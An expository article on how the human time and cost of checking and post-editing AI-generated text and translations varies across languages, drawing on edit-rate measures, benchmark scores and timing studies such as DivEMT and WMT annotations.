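# How the human cost of checking AI output varies across languages

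## What checking AI output involves and how its cost is measured

AI systems write and translate text in hundreds of languages, and some of that text is wrong. A person often has to find and fix the mistakes before anyone publishes the text, acts on it or trains another model on it. The time and money this takes differ from one language to another. Most measurements of this difference come from machine translation, where a reviewer corrects a program's draft.

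Take the English sentence "The Internet combines elements of both mass and interpersonal communication." In an experiment with professional translators in six languages, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), in *DivEMT*, ran it through an open translation model called mBART-50 and handed the drafts over for correction. The Italian translator read the draft, compared it with the English and left it alone. The Ukrainian translator got a draft that means roughly "The Internet unites both mass and inter-human communication", in which "elements" had gone missing. This translator put "elements" back, replaced the verb, swapped "mass" and "inter-human" for words meaning "group" and "personal", and changed the ending of the word for "communication" to fit the new grammar. (The swap is debatable. "Group" is no closer to the English than "mass" was.)

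Both translators had to read the translation, compare it with the source and decide whether anything was wrong, but only the Ukrainian translator then had to find a better wording, type it in and decide that the result was good enough. A chatbot's answer usually has no source sentence to compare it with, so the reviewer has to check it against facts, which they may have to look up.

The comparison with the source text is easy to underrate because a mistranslated sentence can still read well. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes using strong language models to translate school science questions into Indian languages. The output was generally fluent, but the models sometimes weakened or dropped a word such as "except", which changed the correct answer. A reviewer who reads only the translation has no reason to question such a sentence.

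### Post-editing and its three kinds of effort

Post-editing is translators' term for correcting a machine's draft. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, divides it into understanding the source sentence and the draft, identifying any errors, working out how to fix them, and making the changes. The translation industry distinguishes light post-editing, which makes only the essential fixes, from full post-editing, which aims for the quality of a human translation. O'Brien doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly, because organisations disagree about which fixes are essential and which are matters of style.

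The level of editing a study asks for affects comparisons between languages. Sarti and colleagues asked for text of publishable quality, whereas Meetei, Singh and colleagues (2020) asked for light post-editing in *English to Manipuri and Mizo Post-Editing Effort*, a study of two languages of north-eastern India. The minutes recorded in the two studies therefore measure somewhat different jobs, and any comparison of them should include that caveat.

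The usual way to divide up the effort comes from the translation researcher Hans Krings, whose experiments, which Krings and Koby present in *Repairing Texts*, had translators correct machine drafts both with and without the source text in front of them. Krings separated three kinds:

- temporal effort, the time the job takes;
- technical effort, the physical work of deleting, typing, cutting and pasting;
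- cognitive effort, the mental work of reading, comparing and deciding.

Researchers can time editors with a clock and record their typing with a keystroke logger, but they can't measure cognitive effort directly. Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, estimated it by tracking editors' eye movements and asking them to rate their effort on a nine-point scale, and had a separate group think aloud while they worked. Problems of word choice led to long chains of thought, even though editors were not allowed to consult outside sources. Seven of the nine people who thought aloud also reread the whole text after finishing.

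One of the three kinds of effort can be high while another is low. An editor may spend several minutes working out the right technical term and then change two letters. O'Brien notes that translators may produce text faster with a machine draft and still end up more tired. Time matters most for cost because employers pay for it and because it includes much of the other two.

### HTER, the usual count of edits

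Time is awkward to compare across studies, so many researchers report an edit rate instead. The standard one is HTER, short for Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ number of words in the corrected text

The first three operations apply to single words. A shift moves a run of words to another place in the sentence and counts as one edit, regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. Software compares the draft with the corrected version and looks for the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, so HTER does not record the edits the reviewer actually made. For example, if a reviewer deletes a whole sentence and retypes it word for word, the HTER for that sentence is zero.

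Google Translate's Italian draft of the sentence about the Internet makes a short example. It read "Internet combina elementi di comunicazione di massa e interpersonali", and the translator changed the last word to "interpersonale", so that the adjective agrees with the singular "comunicazione". That is one substitution in a corrected text of nine words:

HTER = 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 11%

The Ukrainian correction of the mBART-50 draft takes four substitutions and three insertions in an eleven-word text, or 7 ÷ 11 ≈ 64%. (Snover and colleagues treat punctuation marks as words, which lowers the two figures to 10% and 54%.) One substitution changes only a single letter, the ending of "communication", but counts as much as the new verb. That seems unfair to languages that express grammar through word endings. When Sarti and colleagues counted characters instead of words, Arabic and Turkish scored slightly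 better, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The word-based measure tracked the translators' speed slightly more closely.

The original definition, by Snover and colleagues, instead divides by the average length of existing translations, called references. This prevents an annotator from deliberately lowering the score by writing long corrections. Where no separate reference exists, the divisor has to be the length of the corrected text.

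HTER leaves out much of the work of checking. The untouched Italian draft scores zero, although a professional read it and compared it with the English. Time spent looking things up isn't counted either, and Meetei and colleagues note more generally that HTER captures little of the time and keystrokes needed to produce the final text. Annotators in the original study took 3 to 7 minutes per sentence. They had been coached in how to keep the number of edits low, so their times don't indicate ordinary editing speed, but they do show that changing a few words can take several minutes.

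HTER also leaves out errors that annotators miss, which is a more serious problem for comparing languages. Snover and colleagues gave the corrected sentences to a second set of annotators, who changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average. Nearly all of these changes fixed small slips, such as a wrong verb tense, that the first annotators had overlooked. The second pass raised the average HTER even though the original drafts were the same.

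### A simple model of the cost

A small formula keeps these things apart:

minutes per item = reading time + (errors present × detection rate × minutes per correction)

An item is whatever unit the reviewer handles, such as a sentence or a chatbot answer. Reading time covers reading, comparing and deciding whether anything needs fixing, and the reviewer spends it even on a flawless item. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer notices. Minutes per correction includes looking up the right form as well as typing it. Multiplying the total by the reviewer's pay gives the cost in money. A companion formula gives what remains in the text:

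errors missed = errors present × (1 − detection rate)

Reading time should be a separate term in any measure of checking effort. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they made more than 17,000 corrections to English sentences, some of which had already been through a grammar tool. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was among the factors that most affected the time. The study covers only English, so applying the result to other languages is an assumption, though a fairly safe one.

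*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of automatic graders for translation, puts the cost of having a professional expert evaluate 10,000 translated segments once at about $48,920, or nearly $5 a segment. This does not include the cost of correcting the translations.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose reading takes one minute per item and each correction takes a minute and a half.

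| | Errors present | Detection rate | Minutes per item | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 2 | 90% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Language B | 4 | 40% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Language B, with reviewers as sharp as A's | 4 | 90% | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Language B has twice as many errors but takes less time to check, because its reviewers miss more than half of them. A manager who saw only the timesheets would wrongly conclude that B is the easier language to check.

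Something similar happened with real editors, though within one language. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) gave machine translations of research abstracts, from English into French, to a group of translators and linguists and a group of experts in language processing, the abstracts' field. The translators edited lightly, with an HTER of 8.0, while the experts' figure was more than ten points higher. The translators also missed more errors. In the 24 abstracts that both groups corrected, they left 131 of the machine's errors untouched, while the experts left 68. These counts imply that the translators acted on about 63% of the errors and the experts on about 81%. Taken alone, the translators' lower HTER could be mistaken for a sign of better drafts or an easier job.

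Missed errors explain only part of the gap in HTER. The experts also made many more changes to passages without errors (132 against 75), and some of them were correcting translations of their own papers. The sample is also small, with only four translators. Even so, the group with the lower edit rate also had the lower detection rate, which the edit rate alone would not have shown.

The model makes three simplifications that matter later. In the model, a reviewer who notices an error also fixes it, but in the French abstracts between a tenth and a seventh of the errors that editors acted on were still wrong afterwards. Reading time and detection rate are treated as separate, although a reviewer who reads more slowly, or reads everything twice, will presumably catch more. The modelled cost also grows with every error, whereas in practice it has a ceiling. Sarti and colleagues told their translators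 that they could delete a hopeless draft and start again, so working from a bad enough draft takes about as long as working without one, plus the time needed to recognise that it is hopeless.

The number of "errors present" is also uncertain, because it depends on the standard of whoever counts them. Vadehra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three annotators judged whether each of 200 English sentences was correct, and agreed with one another poorly. Error counts in two languages are comparable only if the standard is roughly the same in both.

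### What "low-resource" means

Discussions of unequal checking costs usually focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak them. Meetei and colleagues classify Manipuri and Mizo as low-resource because data is so limited. They had 18,070 translated sentence pairs to train an English–Manipuri system and 7,500 for English–Mizo. For mBART-50, the number of pairs per language ranged from about 4,000 to 45 million, and Sarti and colleagues describe languages with 100,000 to 250,000 pairs as mid-resourced. Being low-resource is therefore a matter of degree, and people draw the boundary in different places.

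Tools matter as well as text. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026), a survey of how researchers test language technology, counts 2,144 languages in Africa. At least 150 of them have some form of speech recognition, but regional language models cover only 20.

The number of people who speak a language does not determine whether it is low-resource. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists Assamese, Maithili and Sindhi as low-resource, though each has more than ten million speakers. Estonian has only about one million, but it is an official language of the European Union, so models can learn from a large body of translated law. A large number of speakers also doesn't guarantee a supply of reviewers. *Beyond Prompts* says that evaluating a translation requires a native speaker of the target language who has an advanced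 command of the source language and preferably training in linguistics or translation, so only a small fraction of a language's speakers may qualify.

### Three premises

The claim that checking AI output costs more in low-resource languages runs together three premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI output in these languages contains more errors per item.
2. Each error takes a reviewer more minutes to correct.
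3. Fewer people are able and available to do the checking.

They can vary independently. A model could make many errors in a language, but if they are crude, such as English words left in the text, a reviewer can fix each one in seconds. Or the drafts could be good and the reviewers plentiful, but a poor keyboard layout could make every correction slow.

The formula for the cost of checking an item includes the number of errors and the minutes per error, but not the number of reviewers. A shortage of reviewers may raise their pay, but it mostly limits how many items are checked, and unchecked items add nothing to the total cost. Marivate argues most directly that there is a shortage, writing that people with the linguistic and cultural competence to evaluate generated text are "exceptionally scarce" for many low-resource languages. Marivate acknowledges that the evidence is mainly African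 and expects similar patterns in Southeast Asia and the Americas, which the survey documents less fully. LLM judges, language models that grade the output of other models, could help a small number of reviewers cover more items, provided that the judges work in the languages where reviewers are scarce.

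## How many errors current AI systems make in different languages

The first premise, that AI output in low-resource languages contains more errors, was plainly true of 2024 models. That year OpenAI reported GPT-4o's results on school science questions translated into African languages. The model got 94.8% right in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba, so it gave more than six times as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in English. Among 2026 models, the premise still holds for small and cheap ones, and probably for languages with almost no digital text. For the strongest models working in mid-sized languages such as Kazakh or Armenian, the gap has become hard to find.

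### Scores on multiple-choice questions

Developers mostly report differences between languages through multiple-choice exams. The usual one is MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives Global-MMLU results for 14 languages besides English, as they stood in November 2026. The page states each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. For five of the languages, the table below shows how far each model falls short of its English score:

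| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 13.0% |

Every model scores lowest in Yoruba, but the gap from English varies widely between models. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 1.5% lower than its English score. That is about the smallest gap the test can detect, because Anthropic excludes up to 1.7% of the questions, which the model did not answer or a safety filter blocked. For Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four models, the gap is 13%. An organisation with a lot of text to process has an obvious reason to choose the cheapest model, and would then get the larger gap.

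Ratios of correct answers also understate the difference for reviewers, whose work depends on the number of wrong answers. If Haiku hypothetically got 90% right in English, its Yoruba score would be about 78%, and its wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 22%. If Fable got 95% right in English, its wrong answers would rise by over a quarter, from 5% to about 6.4%.

A year earlier the gaps were much wider. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put Yoruba at 46.1% to 78.9% of the English score, depending on the model, and Swahili at 64.7% to 89.5%. The two tables use different translations of the exam, so comparing them doesn't give the exact improvement, but the change of test is unlikely to account for an improvement this large. Newer models don't always do better, however. The article *GPT-5* in MultiLingual, a translation trade publication, reported that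 the standard version of GPT-5 scored slightly below OpenAI's earlier o3 model in all 13 languages tested.

Averages across languages are less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average score of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, including Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba, and 93.0% on an exam in English and ten Indian languages. A model could average 94.0% by scoring 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last one. The system card notes that output quality varies by language.

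The amount of text in a language only partly predicts these scores. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.36 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Yoruba and only 0.70 billion of Swahili, yet all four Claude models do better in Swahili. Their training data may have contained a quite different mix of text, and a raw count doesn't distinguish good text from bad.

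The bigger problem with exams is that they test reading, whereas reviewers check sentences the model wrote. A model has to understand an exam question in Yoruba, but it can answer with a single letter. Writing a small language seems to be harder than reading it. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) trained small translation models for African languages and scored them out of 100 by how closely their output overlapped with human translations. One of the models averaged 57.6 when translating into English and 50.0 when translating from English into thirteen languages, nine of them African. It scored 35.7 from French into Lingala and Wolof. Filtering had left 1,948 French–Lingala sentence pairs for training. Like edit rates, overlap scores can penalise languages with many word endings, so part of this gap may come from the measure.

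Multiple-choice exams also leave out the mistakes that worry chatbot users most. The model only has to pick the right answer from a list, whereas it may invent a fact when answering an open question. Exam scores don't show how often a model invents facts in Yoruba or Swahili, or what share of medical instructions it would mistranslate. Measuring these errors requires separate tests in which someone who knows the language reads the answers.

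### Human scores for translation

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, invites developers to translate the same texts and pays annotators to check the results. The annotators highlight each stretch of text that contains an error, grade the error as minor or major, and score the passage out of 100. WMT (2026) added several smaller languages, including Armenian and Kazakh.

*In the Blind* (2026) comes from a team that took part. For each document in the team's entry, software picked what looked like the best translation from a pool produced by several models. The team then used the published annotations to compare its entry with six strong systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same passages. The table below shows the average score of those six systems, calculated by adding the reported gap to the team's own score. It covers the ten languages in which annotators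 scored the team's translations of more than a hundred English documents. The last two columns show MetricX, an automatic estimate of error that runs from 0 (best) to 25, for GPT-5.5 and for Aya, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| English into | Human score, six strong systems | MetricX, GPT-5.5 | MetricX, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 88.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Ukrainian | 84.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
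| Thai | 84.3 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Indonesian | 82.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Icelandic | 82.5 | 6.2 | 14.9 |
| Armenian | 82.2 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| Russian | 81.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Kazakh | 81.5 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Estonian | 80.3 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Belarusian | 76.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |

The human scores do not rise with the size of the language. Kazakh and Russian are level, although Russian has far more text online. Armenian is within half a point of Indonesian, and that comparison is fairly clean because annotators scored the same number of documents and passages in both. Only Belarusian is clearly behind. *In the Blind* reports that its own entry did badly in Belarusian whichever model the software picked.

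These scores can't be trusted very far as a ranking of languages, because different people mark each language, some more strictly than others, and the texts differ too. For German, where annotators scored only 68 of the team's documents, the same calculation puts the six strong systems at about 69, below every language in the table. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-5.5 writes worse German than Kazakh, and *In the Blind* warns against ranking languages by raw score. The table therefore can't establish that Kazakh output is as free of errors as Russian output, but it does suggest that any remaining difference is small enough for annotators' habits and the choice of texts to hide it.

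Aya does as well as GPT-5.5 in Japanese, Ukrainian, Indonesian and Russian, but far worse in Icelandic, Estonian, Kazakh and Armenian. Automatic scores are rough, and in the same data MetricX badly overrated one open translation model that human annotators marked down. But the difference between 5 and 19 is clear even on a rough measure, and *In the Blind* judges that Aya deserved its poor MetricX scores. The developer's choice of training data also matters. EuroLLM, built mainly for European languages, scores 7.5 in Estonian and 18.8 in Armenian.

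WMT's annotations also provide error counts, unlike exam scores. The team's composite entry averaged 1.58 marked errors per passage, of which 0.55 were major. Translations written from scratch by people averaged 1.22, of which 0.30 were major. Reviewers therefore mark errors even in professional human work, so the baseline for judging AI output should be well above zero.

*In the Blind* breaks its counts down by type of text. The composite entry had 0.57 errors per passage in software menus and messages, 1.05 in news, 1.85 in social media posts and 3.16 in transcripts of speech. The differences are partly due to length, because annotators saw each transcript as a single passage, however long it was. But annotators also scored 30% of the transcripts below 50, compared with only 5.5% of the software passages. That gap is wider than the one between Japanese and Belarusian for the strong systems.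 If an organisation's Thai reviewers handle film subtitles and its German reviewers handle software menus, any difference between the two teams will mostly reflect the type of text.

### The kinds of error that thin data brings

Error counts give different kinds of errors equal weight, and the mix of errors changes as a language's share of the training text shrinks. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages by the number of words in a large cleaned collection of web text. It classes languages with more than 100 billion words as high-resource, those with 2 billion to 100 billion as mid-resource, those with 5 million to 2 billion as low-resource, and those with fewer than 5 million as extreme-low-resource. These boundaries are rough, but they help show where different kinds of errors occur.

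In languages with the least training text, Zamir and colleagues write, language models produce unintelligible output when people use them directly. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they raised accuracy by about 14% by translating each question into English, having a model answer it in English and translating the answer back. Because models build words from fragments, a model that has seen little of a language can also invent words that have a plausible stem and ending but mean nothing. Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation*, examine several other faults in three languages of India, Magahi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi: repeated phrases, English source text copied into the translation, wrong vowel signs, and content with no basis in the source.

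Most of these errors are obvious. Even someone who doesn't know the language can see a repeated phrase or a stray English sentence. Only people who read the language can spot a wrong vowel sign or an invented word, but they will usually notice it.

With somewhat more data, a model writes fluently but may do so in the wrong language, which tends to be a neighbouring one with more text. Zamir and colleagues describe models that switch languages mid-sentence, and *In the Blind* found whole documents in the wrong language. For one of these, a film transcript, the instruction named Kazakh as the target twice, but EuroLLM returned fluent Russian. Three automatic quality scores all rated the Russian version above the best Kazakh one. Had the team relied on such scores alone, 162 of its 3,277 documents would have been in the wrong language.

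The wording of the prompt affects how often a model writes in the wrong script. EuroLLM produced 50 documents in the wrong script with the organisers' plain instruction, and 453 with a longer prompt that asked it to analyse the text in English first. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of language, model and prompt, and a small change to the prompt can multiply the reviewer's work.

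Script errors are the easiest to catch, since Armenian doesn't look like Cyrillic. Russian in place of Kazakh is harder to catch, because both use Cyrillic letters. A Kazakh speaker sees it at once, but a project manager in London may not. The wrong dialect is harder still. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered developers 30 language pairs, including English into Egyptian Arabic. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that 60% of the translations in the contest's data that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Educated Egyptians can read it without trouble, so whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. It may be fine in a contract but absurd in the subtitles of a comedy.

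The hardest errors to spot are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, like the school science questions in Indian languages that had lost the word "except". Such errors occur in large languages too. As a model makes fewer obvious errors, hidden ones probably make up a larger share of those that remain. Reviewers have to compare every sentence with the source to find them, so a drop in errors may not save much reading time.

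Even a careful error count doesn't measure how much work the errors create for a reviewer. A document written in Russian instead of Kazakh might count as one major error, but the reviewer has to translate all of it again. A missing "except" also counts as one major error, and it takes a second to type but perhaps several minutes to find. Exam scores are an even less direct measure of this work, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't correspond to any correction.

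### Languages that the tests miss

The gap has narrowed for the languages that developers test, which tend to be the ones with more text. Zamir and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough of a digital presence to influence model training. They also say that thousands of languages lack test sets and that making new ones for each would cost too much. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* machine-translated existing tests into 198 languages and concluded that the languages researchers usually choose make models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

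Machine-translated tests have their own weakness because translation can bias the result in either direction. A garbled question may lead a model that knows the answer to get it wrong, which makes the gap look too big. If the translation is stiff and close to English, a model trained mostly on English may find it easier than a question written by a native speaker, so the gap looks too small. Human translation avoids much of this. Partly for this reason, Zamir and colleagues had people translate a short version of Global-MMLU, though only into Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut.

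Easy tests also hide differences between languages. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that the best systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, a popular test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, and that the 2026 texts are significantly harder. If every strong system scores near the top in every language, a small gap between languages may only mean that the sentences were too simple to show a larger one.

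For the smallest languages in these contests, both the people and the tools that count errors may be unreliable. *In the Blind* covers sixteen language pairs, but not Northern Sámi, Ladin or Ligurian, which WMT introduced in 2026. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an automatic checker that its developers tuned for Northern Sámi, though none of them speaks it. In 2025 the organisers ranked systems for most languages with a mix of automatic measures. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they used only a simple count of overlapping characters and words for Bhojpuri and for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, because nobody knew whether the other measures worked for those languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that the human annotators for Maasai agreed with one another very little. Any figure for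 the number of errors in Maasai output is therefore highly uncertain.

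## Editing time for the same texts in six languages

Error counts don't show how long the errors take to fix. The most direct comparison between languages comes from DivEMT, the experiment with the sentence about the Internet. Sarti and colleagues timed 18 professional translators, three per language, as they translated the same English texts into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. When editing Google Translate drafts, the Ukrainian translators worked at less than half the speed of the Dutch ones. But they were also much slower when translating from scratch, so the drafts explain only part of the gap.

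### How the experiment worked

The texts were 107 documents of three to five sentences each, taken from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks. The translators worked from scratch, with a draft from Google Translate, or with a draft from mBART-50.

Timing one translator on the same text three times would give misleading results, because by the second attempt they would know the text. Sarti and colleagues therefore gave each document to three translators in each language. In Dutch, for example, one translated it from scratch, another corrected Google's draft and the third corrected mBART's. They reassigned these conditions at random for each new document, but never gave a translator the same condition twice in a row. In each language, every document was translated once under each condition, and every translator worked under all three.

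With this design, a hard document slows work in all three conditions equally, and a slow translator does so roughly equally, so comparing conditions within one language is fair. Comparisons between languages are weaker because the Dutch and Ukrainian figures come from different people.

Editing time is the time a translator had a sentence open, including time spent looking things up. Nobody graded the finished translations, so the share of errors the translators caught is unknown.

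Both systems are now outdated. Google's drafts date from October 2021, and mBART-50 is no stronger. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, had 60 professional translators mark errors in the output of five newer set-ups, some of which use a language model to correct Google's draft. Turkish had about the same share of the errors as Italian, and a smaller share than French or Spanish, though the Turkish sample was slightly smaller and different people marked each language. Nunziatini and Speroni didn't time anyone, so speed comparisons still rely on the 2021 drafts. The speeds for translating from scratch are much less dated because no translation system was involved.

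### Words per minute

For each language, the table gives the median number of English words processed per minute and the number of translated sentence pairs used to train mBART-50.

| English into | Training pairs, mBART-50 | From scratch | mBART-50 draft | Google draft | Speed-up, mBART-50 | Speed-up, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 226,000 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 21.7 | 10% | 84% |
| Dutch | 226,000 | 13.6 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 61% | 119% |
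| Italian | 233,000 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 95% | 96% |
| Turkish | 204,000 | 17.9 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 12% | 34% |
| Ukrainian | 104,000 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 14% | 71% |
| Vietnamese | 127,000 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 23% | 32% |

The speed-ups are themselves medians, so they don't match what you get by dividing one column by another. For Arabic with mBART-50, the reported speed-up is 10%, but 16.3 ÷ 13.1 gives 24%. Italian and Dutch have by far the largest speed-ups by either method. The order of the other four languages depends on the method, so it isn't a sound basis for conclusions.

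Translators editing Google's drafts worked at 28.7 words per minute in Dutch and 12.3 in Ukrainian, a ratio of 2.3. When they translated from scratch, the speeds were 13.6 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.7. Dividing 2.3 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 1.4 attributable to the drafts, but someone who saw only the post-editing times would attribute the whole 2.3 to them.

At these median speeds, a Dutch translator needs 74 minutes to translate a 1,000-word text from scratch and 35 minutes with Google's draft, a saving of 39 minutes. A Ukrainian translator needs 125 minutes from scratch and 81 with the draft, a saving of 44. The draft therefore saved slightly more time in Ukrainian than in Dutch, even though it increased how long Ukrainian took relative to Dutch.

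The Dutch and Italian translators accepted about 25% of Google's sentences unchanged, while the Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators accepted about 3%. The translators only had to spend time reading these sentences.

Automatic quality scores did not predict which languages would gain the most from Google's drafts. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, Google's Vietnamese scored highest of the six at 45.1 and its Dutch scored lowest at 29.1. Dutch also came last on COMET, a score from a neural network. Yet the Dutch translators gained the most from the drafts and the Vietnamese translators the least. The scores were more useful for comparing systems within a language. In all six languages, Google scored higher than mBART-50 and its drafts were quicker to correct.

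The translators' impressions weren't reliable either. Four of the 18 felt that post-editing slowed them down, although all of them worked faster with drafts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that a few terrible drafts stick in the memory.

### Differences between individual translators

Some of the gap between languages may reflect differences between individual translators. Sarti and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate baseline speed for each translator. The estimates imply that the slowest Dutch translator took about 2.5 times as long as the fastest, a larger gap than the one between Dutch and Ukrainian. The ratio was 2.2 for Italian, about 2 for Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian, and 1.4 for Vietnamese.

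The translators differed so much in speed that three per language is a very small sample. When they translated from scratch, only Turkish differed significantly from Ukrainian. A rough calculation from the spread of the translators' baselines suggests that two languages would have to differ by a factor of about 1.9 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Dutch and Ukrainian differed by a factor of 1.7, so although these three Ukrainian translators were slower from scratch than the three Dutch ones, another three might not have been.

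The translators' backgrounds don't explain who was fast either. The fastest of the three Ukrainian translators had the least experience and reported the weakest English, but the slowest of the three Dutch translators also had the least experience in their group.

The benefit of a draft is easier to measure, because the same people worked with and without one. The model estimates that Google's drafts cut the time by about 59% in Dutch and Italian, 39% in Ukrainian and 30% in Vietnamese. mBART-50's drafts cut it by 46% in Italian and 40% in Dutch, but by only 16% to 20% in the other four languages.

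I̶n̶ these estimates, two things could still mislead.

The model includes a baseline speed for each translator but assumes that everyone working in a language gains equally from a draft. With three translators per language, that is a strong assumption, and it probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Practice with post-editing could account for part of the Dutch and Italian advantage. Four of the six Dutch and Italian translators spent at least 40% of their working time on post-editing, compared with two of the other twelve, and all three Turkish translators spent less than 20%. But translators may also get more post-editing work in languages where the drafts are good.

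*Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) again found strong individual differences in speed, this time among eight professionals correcting newer drafts, which a language model had produced in Dutch.

### What language structure explains

mBART-50 produced the drafts in both Arabic and Dutch, and it had the same number of training pairs for each language. Dutch translators gained 61% from the drafts, while Arabic translators gained 10%. This is the best evidence in DivEMT that something about a language other than its number of training pairs affects how useful a draft is.

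Grammar is one possible explanation. Linguists measure how many forms a typical word takes with a figure called the mean size of paradigm. It is 1.00 for Vietnamese, where words don't change, 1.16 for Dutch, 1.30 for Italian, 1.42 for Ukrainian, 1.67 for Arabic and 2.28 for Turkish. The three languages with the most word forms gained least from mBART-50. But Vietnamese has the fewest and gained only 23%, so distance from English may also matter. Neither explanation accounts well for the gap between Ukrainian, which gained 14%, and Italian, which gained 95%. The two are fairly close in word forms and equally far from English in sentence structure on the measure that Sarti and colleagues use. Ukrainian had less than half as much training data as Italian, which may be the simpler reason.

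A later reanalysis of the same data, *Morphological complexity as a predictor of cognitive effort in neural machine translation* (2024), reports that languages with rich word forms, such as Ukrainian and Turkish, require more editing time, keystrokes and pauses. The medians fit this finding for Ukrainian but not for Turkish, which was the fastest language when translators worked from scratch and the second fastest with either kind of draft. The choice of unit might explain the conflict. Turkish expresses in one word what English spreads over several, so time per Turkish word would look long even where time per English word is short.

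Across the six languages, the rank correlation between variety of word forms and editing speed with Google's drafts is only 0.2, so languages with more word forms tended slightly towards faster editing. The correlation with the speed-up from mBART-50 is −0.7, which is in the expected direction, but with six languages it would need to reach about −0.9 to be significant. Rich grammar may well make a weak system's drafts less useful, but the medians don't support the broader claim that it makes editing slow.

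### Timing data from a translation agency

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) covers far more people. It analyses company records of 90 million words that 879 linguists translated for the agency TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021. The table shows the speed range for the middle half of jobs, in source words per hour. The last column is for revision, in which a second linguist checks the post-edited text.

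| English into | From scratch | Post-editing | Revision after post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 530–1,420 | 810–1,800 | 4,400–10,450 |
| Dutch | 440–1,010 | 680–1,740 | 2,330–6,380 |
| Finnish | 470–910 | 490–980 | 1,870–4,390 |
| French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 | 2,130–5,350 |
| German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 | 2,080–6,110 |
| Italian | 290–720 | 500–1,420 | 1,730–4,380 |
| Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 | 1,040–2,820 |
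| Portuguese | 330–710 | 390–750 | 1,940–5,260 |
| Spanish | 350–890 | 650–1,470 | 2,160–5,220 |
| Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 | 2,820–6,860 |

Dutch and Italian appear in both studies. In DivEMT, translating from scratch was about 1.5 times as fast into Dutch as into Italian. Both ends of the agency's range for Dutch are 1.4 to 1.5 times those for Italian, and its records cover 180 linguists in the two languages. The match suggests that languages can differ in speed even without machine translation, though DivEMT's three translators per language are too few to prove it.

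On average, post-editing was 66% faster than translating from scratch. Terribile also calls this a 66% time saving, but a job done at 1.66 times the speed takes 40% less time. The average change in speed ranged from a 130% gain in French to a 7% loss in Swedish, where linguists were already very fast without drafts.

The Polish average shows how a minority of jobs can distort such figures. Its 18% gain comes from 11% of the jobs, whose recorded speeds averaged 2,522 words per hour. One job ran at 9,721 words per hour, which would barely leave time to read the English and the draft, let alone edit. Without the extreme values on either side, post-editing was 4% slower than translating from scratch. Terribile concludes that post-editing reduced speed in 89% of Polish jobs, but this doesn't follow from the lower average over those jobs, many of which may still have been faster than they would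 have been from scratch.

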